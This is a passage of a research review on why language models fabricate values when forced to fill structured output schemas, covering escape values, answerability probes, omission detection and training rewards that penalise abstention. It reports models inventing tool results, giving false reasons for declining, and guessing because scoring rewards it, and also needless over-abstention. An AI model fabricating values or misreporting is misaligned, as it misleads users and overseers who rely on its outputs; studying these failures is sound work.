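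Adding an escape value, which is one extra option per field, stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing values in both of Usman's tests. The same change may barely help weaker models.

### Models that pass over an honest answer

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured this second fault with constrained decoding alone, keeping the prompt identical. Three small Qwen3 models had to choose one of ten software tools for a user's request, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. Half of the 400 requests had no suitable tool. The constraint limited the models to the ten tool names and "None", so they could always decline.

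The smallest model correctly declined 65% of the English requests that had no suitable tool when it could write freely, but only 35.5% under the format constraint. The constraint also raised its rate of correct tool choices from 26% to 43%. Across three model sizes and two languages, the constraint lowered the rate of correct declining in four of six cases, by up to 29.5 points, and did not clearly raise it in any. It improved tool choice in all six, so a developer who tested only requests that had a suitable tool would have seen only the improvement.

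Part of the loss came from shorter answers, since the unconstrained models could also explain themselves. With length held equal, the restriction alone still lowered scores by 9 to 24 points in English, while in Korean some scores fell and others rose. In an exploratory analysis, the constraint did little damage when the forbidden tokens held less than about half of the model's probability, but the damage rose steeply beyond that, which fits the arithmetic of masking. The size of the effect may not carry over to value extraction or to larger models, because these models were choosing tools and the largest has only 4 billion parameters.

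Adding a requirement to the output format sometimes reduces invention. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as an account balance with a tool that never returned anything usable. The model answered in prose with no schema, and 14.1% of its answers were dishonest. Nearly all of these asserted a value that the tool had not supplied, and a few gave a false reason for declining. When the researchers required a line before each answer stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", dishonest answers fell to 0.9%. They fell only to 6.5% when the researchers told the model to verify the tool's output but gave it no label for reporting failure.

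This is good evidence that a model benefits from an explicit place to report missing information, but it has two weaknesses. The added text also listed what counts as a failure, including nulls and redacted values, so the list may have caused some of the improvement. And every lookup in the main experiment failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have got a perfect score. The experiment cannot show how many good values the extra line would have led a model to report as failures.

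Offering an escape value may make models omit information that is in the source. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that offering "Unknown" as an option can make models abstain too much. Paudel added a line to the prompt saying that fewer items were fine. On average, this eliminated the padding, but the models then missed more of the genuine requests. GPT-5.5 filled in all 20 transcribed tickets correctly, so an escape value need not cause omissions when a strong model has clear evidence. A developer using any other model should measure both invented and omitted values before and after adding an escape value.

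### Why schemas barely affect accuracy in other tests

Research on output formats began with the concern that they make models reason less well. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats could hurt performance on reasoning tasks but help with classification. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on a set of medical diagnosis problems when it had to answer in JSON. The suggested reason was that a restricted list of answers leaves fewer ways to choose wrongly, though this helps only if the right diagnosis is on the list.

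Later studies differ on whether accuracy falls mainly because a format is requested or because it is enforced. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that asking for a format lowered open models' accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Most recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse on 200 school mathematics problems, where the request barely lowered accuracy but enforcement lowered it by 1.2 points for one model, 4.4 for another and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. When Nguyen and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained models with the same prompt and the same expected format, the constrained ones did at least as well. All of these tests used questions that have an answer, so none measured fabrication.

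*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to real extraction. It compares 21 models on text passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, with the schema included in every prompt. For three models, the researchers also had the provider enforce the schema on the 115 meeting transcripts. With enforcement, the share of values that exactly matched the reference answer changed by between -0.007 and +0.033.

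Even these small changes may have little to do with whether the values are correct. The benchmark gives no credit for values in a record that breaks the schema, so a model can raise its score just by producing more valid records. Dividing each accuracy figure by the share of valid records gives a rough accuracy for the valid records alone.

| Model | All records: schema in prompt → enforced | Valid records: schema in prompt → enforced |
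|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Among valid records, enforcing the output format changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* reports a similar result from a travel-booking system. When the model was given real flight data, it was about equally accurate in Markdown (a simple text layout), JSON and a format enforced by the provider.

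These results don't contradict GPT-5.5's jump from 0% to 100%, because the experiments changed different things. Singh and colleagues chose questions whose answers were in the transcript, so the schema always allowed the right answer. Enforcement could remove only invalid outputs, and the proof by Nguyen and colleagues predicts no harm in that case. Usman chose questions whose only right answer was to decline, then removed that answer from the schema. Singh and colleagues also included the schema in the prompt in both conditions, so their comparison doesn't measure any effect of requesting the format. That request alone was enough to make GPT-5.5 fabricate.

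A real form contains both fields that are present in the source and fields that are missing from it, like the age and the smoking status in the clinic example. If only one field in twenty is missing, overall accuracy can fall by at most five percentage points, even when the schema forces the model to invent a value for every missing field.

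## Does the model recognise that the information is missing?

Models often recognise that information is missing, in the limited sense that their internal state differs depending on whether the passage contains the answer. A simple classifier using this state can usually distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, even when the model answers both. Models are much worse at finding an omission when they aren't told what to look for.

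An invented value can therefore come from either of two failures. The model may not detect the gap, and process a clinic note with no smoking status much like a note that has one. Or it may detect the gap and fill in the field anyway. GPT-5.5 clearly detected the gap in Usman's test, since it declined to describe the missing replies in prose. It still invented a reaction when the schema required one. The small open models mostly invented a reaction in both formats, so we cannot tell from their answers which failure occurred.

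A relevance gate depends on a model that can detect when a value is missing. If the extracting model cannot detect this, it will probably also approve the passage when it acts as the gate, and only a different model can help. If it detects that the value is missing but fills in the field anyway, asking it separately whether the value is there may be enough.

### Reading answerability from a model's activations

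A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a passage answers a question. Probing requires access to the activations, so the studies below all used open models.

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. Each question came with a passage that did not always contain the answer. One prompt asked only for an answer, and another added a hint that the question might be unanswerable. The researchers also trained probes on the activations behind the first token of the model's answer, using 800 examples for each probe.

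The table gives F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for detecting unanswerable questions. Each range covers the scores of the three models. The last column gives the score for calling every question unanswerable, calculated from the sizes of the test sets.

| Dataset | Plain prompt | Prompt with hint | Probe, plain prompt | Always "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (Wikipedia passages) | 37–46 | 85–92 | 83–90 | 67 |
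| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 6–22 | 84–86 | 86–87 | 82 |
| MuSiQue (facts from several paragraphs) | 7–17 | 54–75 | 76–78 | 57 |

On SQuAD and MuSiQue, the probes detected a signal of whether a question was answerable, but the models' answers mostly didn't reflect it. The Natural Questions result is much weaker than it looks, because most of the test questions were unanswerable and a rule that labels every question unanswerable does almost as well as the probe.

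With the hint, the models' answers reflected most of what the probes could detect, and on SQuAD they did slightly better than the probes. This is encouraging for a relevance gate, which also works by raising the possibility that the answer is missing. But the hint also lowered the models' F1 on answerable questions by 8.3% on average.

Two further tests suggest that the signal affects what the model writes. In the first, Slobodkin and colleagues kept several candidate answers instead of only the most probable one, and counted a response as recognising that the question was unanswerable if any candidate said so. With three candidates, one model's F1 on SQuAD rose from 50 to 65. In the second, they altered the activations so that no linear classifier could recover answerability from them, and the model's F1 without the extra candidates fell from 50 to 31. The alteration also reduced exact matches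 on answerable questions from 87% to 82%.

### From a probe to a single direction

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, replaced the trained classifier with a subtraction. They averaged a model's activations over unanswerable questions and subtracted the average over answerable ones:

v = mean activation (unanswerable) − mean activation (answerable)

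The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. A new question's score is the projection of its activation onto v, and a question that scores above some threshold is classified as unanswerable. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for unanswerable questions and (1, 2) for answerable ones. Then v would be (4, 0), a question's score would be its first number, and a sensible threshold would be about 3.

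This method identified 84% of unanswerable questions with Llama 3 8B and 82% with Gemma 3 12B when the researchers derived and tested the direction on the same dataset. A conventional probe identified slightly more, 87% and 86%, but its figure fell by an average of 30.2% on datasets it had not seen, compared with 7.4% for the direction. The true accuracy may be a little higher, because 26 of 100 manually reviewed errors came from wrong labels in the datasets.

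Lavi and colleagues also added the direction to the activations while the models were running. At the greatest strength they tested, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting the direction cut abstention to 19.4% and 2.0% respectively. The direction therefore influences whether the models abstain, which is partly expected because the researchers chose it from many candidates for its power to make the model write "unanswerable". Adding the direction isn't a remedy for fabrication, since a model that rejects nearly every question would leave nearly every field blank.

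Llama 3.1 8B, which usually invented a reaction even in prose, is closely related to one of these models. Lavi's results make it plausible that such a model represents that the information is missing but answers anyway, though nobody has probed Llama 3.1 8B on Usman's posts.

### What a probe can and cannot prove

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these studies and the most careful about alternative explanations. It probed six current open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Probes trained on SQuAD and tested on MuSiQue, or the reverse, scored 0.77 to 0.90.

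A probe might succeed by detecting differences in wording unrelated to whether the answer is missing. To check this, Kamiński and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only which words appeared in the text. It scored 0.48 on MuSiQue, where every question appears once with the necessary paragraphs and once with a similar but useless paragraph swapped in. A probe could still be detecting the swap itself, but that would not easily explain the transfer to SQuAD, which makes questions unanswerable in a different way, by asking about things the passage leaves out.

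The same control, a word-only classifier, scored 0.94 on a dataset that includes questions nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. It scored this high because the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and were worded differently. A high probe score on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model represents unanswerability.

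Even a sound probe shows only that the information is available in the activations, not that the model uses it. Kamiński and colleagues did not alter the activations to test this, and they describe their results as correlational. The experiments by Slobodkin, Lavi and their colleagues go further, but they too used ordinary questions rather than schemas with required fields. Outside researchers cannot run such tests on GPT-5.5 or Claude because those models' activations are not public.

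Kamiński and colleagues also used the probe as a gate, replacing the model's answer with an abstention whenever the probe classified a question as unanswerable. Across four models, the gate raised the share of questions handled correctly from 32–43% to 52–61%, but a one-line instruction to abstain raised it to 58–66%. The researchers had trained the gate on other kinds of question, and in the two models they examined more closely, it fired on 94–99% of mathematics problems but on none of the SQuAD questions. It could usually rank questions within a dataset by how answerable they were, but the cut-off between "present" and "missing" did not carry over from one dataset to another. Anyone building such a gate for clinic notes would need labelled clinic notes to set the cut-off.

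### A default of declining in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and found that it declines to answer by default. According to their explanation, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, a question about something the model knows activates features, or recognisable patterns of internal activity, that suppress this default and let it answer. If the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, these features can wrongly suppress the default, and the model may make something up. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* notes that Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in a small Google model and tested them by intervening on them.

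This research concerns facts that a model learned in training, whereas extraction concerns facts in a passage. But the two could interact. If a clinic note names a common drug but gives no dose, the familiar name might still suppress the default. This is a conjecture, though it would fit the memorised constants described below.

### Why omissions are hard to find

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find missing text. Each model received poems, number sequences and proposed software changes, along with copies missing about 10% of the lines, and was asked to list the missing lines. A simple file-comparison program could do this perfectly. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%, and no model exceeded 40% on the software changes.

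The task was hard because the lines were missing. When the researchers inserted foreign lines into the poems instead, three models found them with an F1 of nearly 99.5%. In the main test, the same models scored 74%, 33% and 30% at finding lines missing from poems.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. The model finds relevant tokens by matching a key that each one carries, and a deleted line leaves no key to match. When the researchers put a placeholder where each line had been, performance improved by 35.7% on average. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a placeholder also turns the task into a search for visible markers. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

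AbsenceBench is weaker evidence about relevance gates than its results might suggest. Its models had to identify which of several hundred lines were missing. A gate checks for one named field, such as smoking status, so the model can search for it and report that it found none.

### Clinical notes and the value of a named question

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compares these two ways of asking in a study of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations. Developers often check such notes with a second model, called a judge, which reads the transcript and the note and flags errors. The researchers took accurate notes and either removed one fact or added or altered one, then compared the judge's scores for the flawed and clean versions.

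Across eight judge designs, the judge scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact. When a fact was missing, the judge did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would achieve 50%. Rewording the prompt, optimising it automatically and taking votes did not make the judges usable for finding omissions in single notes. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

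Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. A pipeline that did this caught 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean notes. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to having a list of concrete facts and the rest to giving a separate verdict on each fact.

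The second step closely resembles a relevance gate, with the note as the passage and the fact as the field, so the improvement is evidence that it helps to name the field in the question. The detection rates are still low, but they probably understate what a gate could do. In 57 of the 293 notes with a removed fact, the fact was still stated elsewhere in the note, so a gate that answered "present" would have been right. Excluding those notes could raise the rates to at most 31% and 46%. The judge may also have missed some facts when listing them, and a gate doesn't need that step because the schema already names the fields.

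### Where the invented value comes from

More than half of the values invented for the British funding calls had no source in the document. An audit of materials-science papers gives some idea of where such values come from. Sharma (2026), in *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, used a small open model, Qwen3 4B, to extract the settings and results of computer simulations from 69 documents. Several kinds of invention appeared:

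- The model returned well-known constants in records for papers about other materials. One was 3.64 ångströms, the spacing of atoms in an ideal form of penta-graphene, a proposed sheet of carbon.
- It produced smooth series of plausible numbers, such as binding energies that ran in steps from −7.1 to −7.7 electronvolts.
- It entered placeholders such as 0.0 or 1.0 where the schema demanded a number and the paper gave none.

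The constants almost certainly came from training, since a guess would be unlikely to match a published value exactly. The smooth series have no single source, but they look like the tables that materials papers usually contain. The placeholders result from the schema.

In another 30 cases, or 5.7%, the model marked a value as reported but gave as evidence a statement that the authors had not reported it. These cases are the most direct sign in the audit that the model detected missing information and still marked it as reported, although a model this small may simply have contradicted itself.

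Sharma's software deleted any number that did not appear in the paper. It removed 51 values, or 16.4% of those it could test. This is only a rough measure of fabrication, because a correct value that the model had converted to another unit would also fail the test, and an invented value would pass if the same number appeared elsewhere in the paper.

Blank fields in the same audit are poor evidence that the model recognised a gap. An expert checked 201 decisions about whether a paper reported a setting, and the published rates imply that 36 of the settings were missing and 165 were present. On a laptop, the system correctly treated 31 of the 36 as missing, but it also treated 54 of the 165 as missing. Well over half of its blanks were therefore for settings the paper had reported. Some of these errors arose because the model's output had collapsed into an empty record for the whole paper,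 which does not show that it recognised any particular value as absent.

Models may also fill gaps with whatever usually happens in a procedure. Rathore, Ray and Kumar (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)*, had six models extract steps, materials, temperatures and durations from 1,530 sentences about making zeolites, a class of industrial catalysts. They conclude that models "fill in gaps" from knowledge of typical experiments, but do not report how often this happens. In their one example, a model extracted the word "then" as the duration of a stirring step. This is unconvincing because the model misread a word in the sentence instead of supplying a typical duration, such as "two hours".

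Fox and colleagues mention a better example from a companion study of three commercial note-writing products. Two of them produced notes of telephone consultations that recorded a physical examination, which is impossible by telephone. The products had rewritten things the patient said as examination findings, following the usual form of clinical notes.

The same pattern appears in medical research. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 117 publications on extracting data from reports of clinical studies. It describes models trained further on randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance. When these models processed papers that were not trials, they invented the details a trial would have. Other models, without this extra training, made up numbers of participants.

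The review cites a single publication for each of these two findings, gives no rates, and covers research only up to September 2024. The finding about trials is still informative because the invented details matched what the models had seen in training. If nearly every training example contains a treatment group and a number of participants, a model has little chance to learn that a paper may have neither.

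## Does training reward a completed form over a blank one?

Training often rewards an answer over "I don't know", and models trained this way abstain less. In one experiment, models trained on maths problems that all had answers rarely declined an unanswerable question. When a tenth of the training problems had no answer, three of the four models declined about 80% of the unanswerable ones. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to guess. PhantomFill proposes more specifically that training for a valid format has this effect, which the experiment does not show.

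### Strict training for format, weaker training for abstention

GPT-5.5 described missing replies whenever a schema required it to. Usman hypothesizes that this happens because developers train models to treat a schema as a hard constraint, which constrained decoding can then enforce, but train abstention only as a soft preference. Under this hypothesis, a model follows the schema even when an honest answer would break it, unless its developers trained it to handle this conflict.

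The experiment did not test this interpretation, because Usman measured what finished models do and did not train any. The hypothesis rests on one cited paper about constrained decoding and another about training models to say "I don't know", and neither compares how strictly commercial developers train the two behaviours. The exception also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any model that refuses can be counted as one trained for the conflict, while a model that complies confirms the hypothesis.

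A format can override abstention only in a model that would otherwise abstain. Just two of the thirteen models reliably abstained in prose. When the schema had no escape values, GPT-5.5 filled it in and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly refused.

Usman bases the case for training mainly on the three Claude models. The smallest, Haiku 4.5, and the largest, Opus 4.8, mostly refused to fill in the schema without escape values, while Sonnet 4.6, which is larger and newer than Haiku, usually filled it in. Since neither size nor age predicts this pattern, Usman concludes that resistance depends on whether the developer trained the model to resist.

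The comparison shows that a larger and newer model can be less resistant than a smaller one from the same company. It cannot show why, because the three models differ in size, age and training, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether any of them was trained for this conflict. Sonnet also invented a reaction in 98% of its prose answers, so there were almost no abstentions for the format to override.

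Haiku's results fit the hypothesis badly. It invented a reaction in more than half of its prose answers, but never when the schema required one and allowed no alternative. If format compliance took priority over abstention, the strictest schema should have produced the most inventions. Perhaps requiring a quotation from nonexistent replies made it more obvious that the information was missing, but the experiment did not test this.

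### Why guessing pays on a test

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

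"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model has followed instructions. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a decent answer that contains an invented detail. A developer who selects models by these scores will tend to select models that guess.

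Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, an "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is zero when p equals t and positive when p is larger, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. At 0.75, the formula gives 3, but Kalai and colleagues print 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.

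The arithmetic is sound, but the step from test scores to model behaviour is an assumption, because Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under two scoring rules and compare the results. Much of their paper concerns facts that a model could not learn reliably in training, such as an obscure person's birthday, whereas in extraction the answer, if there is one, is in the source text. The closest they come to extraction is their point that a model that can search for information still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing and the test gives no credit for abstaining.

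### The same arithmetic for a single field

In extraction, a model can be right by returning a stated value or by returning null when the source states none. Let *a* be the probability that the source does not state the value, and *b* the probability that the model's best guess is right. If either kind of correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, returning null scores *a* on average and guessing scores *b*, so null is the better answer when *a* is greater than *b*. If correct nulls score nothing, returning null always scores zero and guessing never scores lower.

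Suppose the clinic note is a scanned form with a mark near "former" in the smoking section. If the mark is faint, the model assigns a 60% probability that it is a smudge, 35% that it is a tick for "former" and 5% that it is a tick for another option. If the mark is clearer, the probabilities are 40%, 55% and 5%. The table shows the expected scores.

| Scoring rule | Faint mark: null | Faint mark: "former" | Clearer mark: null | Clearer mark: "former" |
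|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only correct values earn a point | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Correct nulls also earn a point | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Correct nulls earn a point and wrong values lose one | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Crediting nulls is enough to make null the best answer for the faint mark. But this scoring counts an invented value and an omitted one as equally bad, so "former" is still the best answer for the clearer mark, even though it will be wrong 45% of the time. A clinic that considers inventions worse than omissions needs the penalty in the last row.

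A typed note that never mentions smoking is a simpler case. The value is almost certainly absent, so a guess scores nothing. If a correct null also scores nothing, the scoring favors neither answer. It would then reward guessing on doubtful fields without penalizing it on blank ones, which may be how the habit spreads to blank fields.

### How a benchmark can credit nulls

The ExtractBench that Zhang and colleagues released in July 2026 shows that crediting nulls is practical. It scores a field with a single value as follows.

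| Reference answer | Model returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A value | The same value | Correct |
| A value | A different value | Miss |
| A value | Null, or no field | Miss |
| Null | Null, or no field | Correct |
| Null | A value | Miss |

A miss lowers both precision and recall. In the clinic example, the record that leaves the missing field null (54, 148/92, null) scores three out of three, and the record with an invented "never" scores two.

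This credit does not apply to lists. If a document contains no medications and the model returns an empty list, the list adds nothing to the score, although invented rows would lower precision.

Another rule could favour invention if the schema were badly designed. Zhang and colleagues score the whole document zero if a system rejects the schema or returns no JSON record. A form might have 20 required fields, one of which has no value in the document and does not accept null. A model that explains the problem in prose, as Haiku did, would score 0%, while a model that invents the missing value and gets the rest right would score 95%. The problem should not arise in ExtractBench itself, where the correct answer for a blank field is null. But a developer who trained a model on scores like these, using schemas that do not accept null, would train it to invent values even without any special preference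 for tidy forms.

### What happens to abstention during training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then train it on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). Many add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

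*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention after each of these stages in Tülu 3, a series of models built on Llama 3.1 8B with published intermediate versions. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question. But on questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, the kind closest to a blank field, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning examples included too few such questions. If so, some of the damage occurred before any reward was involved, because the model rarely saw a good answer that pointed out a gap.

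The reinforcement learning stage then reduced abstention overall. It rewarded correct answers to maths problems and compliance with instructions that a program can check, so it may have included the kind of format reward in Usman's hypothesis. However, the published comparison does not separate the effects of the two rewards.

In the benchmark's best-known result, two models trained to reason at length before answering abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less even on maths and science questions, where the reasoning training had raised their accuracy. Some of these questions were standard problems with everything before the final question removed. The reasoning models often made up the missing details, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

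This is weaker evidence about rewards than it looks, because both models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's solutions, not directly from rewards. They may have copied habits that the stronger model learned through reinforcement learning, but they may also have learned from examples that always ended in an answer. Another model judged which responses were abstentions, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. All the models are also well over a year old.

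### Paying for "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, provide the best causal evidence, because they changed only the training data. They trained four open models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A response earned 1 point for correctly answering an answerable problem or for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

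In the standard version, every problem had an answer, so "I don't know" could never earn a reward. The other version replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, usually made by deleting or blurring a condition. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

The table shows results for unanswerable maths word problems, unanswerable factual questions (such as where all aliens are located) and ordinary school maths problems. Each cell gives the result after standard training, then after training with 10% unanswerable problems.

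| Model | Declined unanswerable maths | Declined unanswerable factual questions | Correct on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Standard training also made the models less likely to decline unanswerable maths problems. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of them before training and 8% afterwards. None of the models had declined many to begin with, so adding unanswerable problems to the training could raise the rate by more than standard training could lower it.

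These results fit the arithmetic of Kalai and colleagues well. The models almost stopped outputting "I don't know" when that answer could not earn a point. Most of them learned to use it when it was sometimes rewarded. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in training, and with 30% it declined to answer about 90% of unanswerable questions.

Accuracy usually fell by 0 to 5 percentage points when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, but by up to 10 points on a set of 40 competition questions. When 50% were unanswerable, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. The published scores do not show how many of the lost correct answers became unnecessary refusals and how many became wrong answers. Some of the loss may come from bad training data, because a manual check found that about 13% of the problems labelled unanswerable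 were not valid examples.

The results on factual questions are less convincing because all the answerable test questions were maths or physics problems. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything that was not a maths problem would also have declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Shi and colleagues take the result as a sign that the models reason about the limits of their knowledge, but they would need to test the models on answerable factual questions to show it.

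The experiment also suggests an alternative to Usman's hypothesis. In both versions, the models had to put their final answer in a marked box, and "I don't know" was a valid entry, so the required format always allowed abstention. Rewarding correct answers was enough to make the models stop abstaining, even though honesty and format did not conflict.

### Missing function arguments

Function calling is closer to filling in a form, because the model calls external software, such as a weather service, by writing a short JSON record with required fields, known as arguments. If a user asks for a forecast without naming a city, the model should ask which city rather than make one up.

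For *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built 1,062 test questions by having a language model rewrite requests that a tool could handle, leaving out one required argument from each. Another 1,295 questions could not be answered with the tools provided, and 1,295 required an ordinary tool call. The tested model had to prefer the right response among four: answering directly, calling a tool, asking for more information, or declining.

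Ross and colleagues found that public training sets contain many examples of correct calls and far fewer in which the model should not make a call. Two popular sets have no examples with missing information. Models trained on them learn almost entirely from complete forms, much like the models in the previous section that learned from clinical trial reports.

They then trained two small models on examples of all three situations, using supervised fine-tuning and, separately, preference training. The F1 score below measures how well a model chooses among the four responses. The last column gives accuracy on a different benchmark, where a tool call is always the right response.

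| Model and training | Choosing the right response (F1) | Correct tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, usual training data | 29.7 | 57.9% |
| 4B, new examples, supervised | 48.1 | 51.7% |
| 4B, new examples, preference | 51.0 | 54.0% |
| 8B, usual training data | 31.9 | 62.2% |
| 8B, new examples, supervised | 49.4 | 57.5% |
| 8B, new examples, preference | 52.4 | 62.5% |

The new examples greatly improved the choice of response, but supervised fine-tuning made both models too cautious, and they made fewer correct calls. Preference training avoided this in the larger model and reduced it in the smaller one, possibly because it contrasts good and bad responses to the same request. In some pairs, the better response was a complete call and the worse one lacked a required argument. The preference data also contained a larger share of cases where a call was right, which could explain part of the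 difference.

These scores combine all the situations, so they do not measure how often the models invented arguments. Ross and colleagues report that their trained models asked for the missing information more than half the time but still often made the call with an invented argument. Better training examples helped but did not solve the problem in models of this size.

### Valid records with and without honest blanks

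*EviBench* is closer to extraction than the experiments with maths problems because the models had to return a full record with a fixed schema. The questions are about products sold in live video broadcasts, and the evidence may be missing or contradictory. Each record has seven fields, including one for the requested value and one for whether the model is abstaining. Of the 3,182 questions, 668 require abstention.

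The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train four open instruction-following models on 7,996 examples each. They then trained the models further with several other methods, including a standard form of reinforcement learning and a method of their own. Their method trains on two versions of each question with different evidence and gives a bonus for every field the model gets right in both.

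Each pair of numbers in the table shows the percentage of questions on which the model abstained, first for questions that required abstention and then for answerable ones.

| Model | Original | Supervised | Standard reinforcement | Paired reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 16 / 26 | 53 / 23 | 49 / 22 | 59 / 16 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 23 / 27 | 83 / 13 | 84 / 15 | 89 / 11 |
| TLive-Omni 4B | 47 / 23 | 92 / 29 | 89 / 29 | 99 / 27 |
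| TLive-Omni 9B | 56 / 33 | 86 / 26 | 90 / 28 | 95 / 26 |

The original models returned a valid record 97% to 99.9% of the time, but abstained in only 16% to 56% of the cases that required it. Following a format and leaving a value blank are evidently separate skills, and these models had learned the first much better, which is the imbalance Usman describes. The results don't show that one skill had displaced the other, because the schema always allowed the models to abstain and they mostly failed to do so.

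Supervised fine-tuning then raised correct abstention by 31 to 61 percentage points, and at least 99% of records were still valid. Needless abstention fell in three models but rose by six points in TLive-Omni 4B. That model correctly abstained about 300 more times but also left about 150 more answerable questions unanswered.

Standard reinforcement learning had no consistent effect on correct abstention, which rose slightly in two models and fell slightly in the other two. The paired method improved on supervised fine-tuning in all four. Without the method's bonus, Qwen2.5-Omni's correct abstention fell from 59% to 50%, so the bonus seems to matter. The method's reward also treats answering without sufficient evidence as a worse error than abstaining needlessly, and the clinic would want the same.

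These results apply only partly to missing values. In 426 of the 668 cases that require abstention, the model should abstain because sources contradict each other. Only the other 242 involve insufficient evidence alone, so a model could improve a great deal by learning to spot contradictions.

### Rewards for a valid format

Developers do reward format directly when they train models by reinforcement learning. Four reward designs from 2026 combine such a reward with one for abstention:

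- *GRACE* (2026) gives zero to any response with a format error before it looks at the content.
- *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) gives half a point for the right format and a full point for "No Answer" when a question has no answer.
- *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds a point for format to a separate reward for refusing unanswerable questions, and requires "I don't know" to appear in the same marked box as any other answer.
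- *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) makes the model judge first whether a question is answerable, and rewards it for acting consistently with that judgement.

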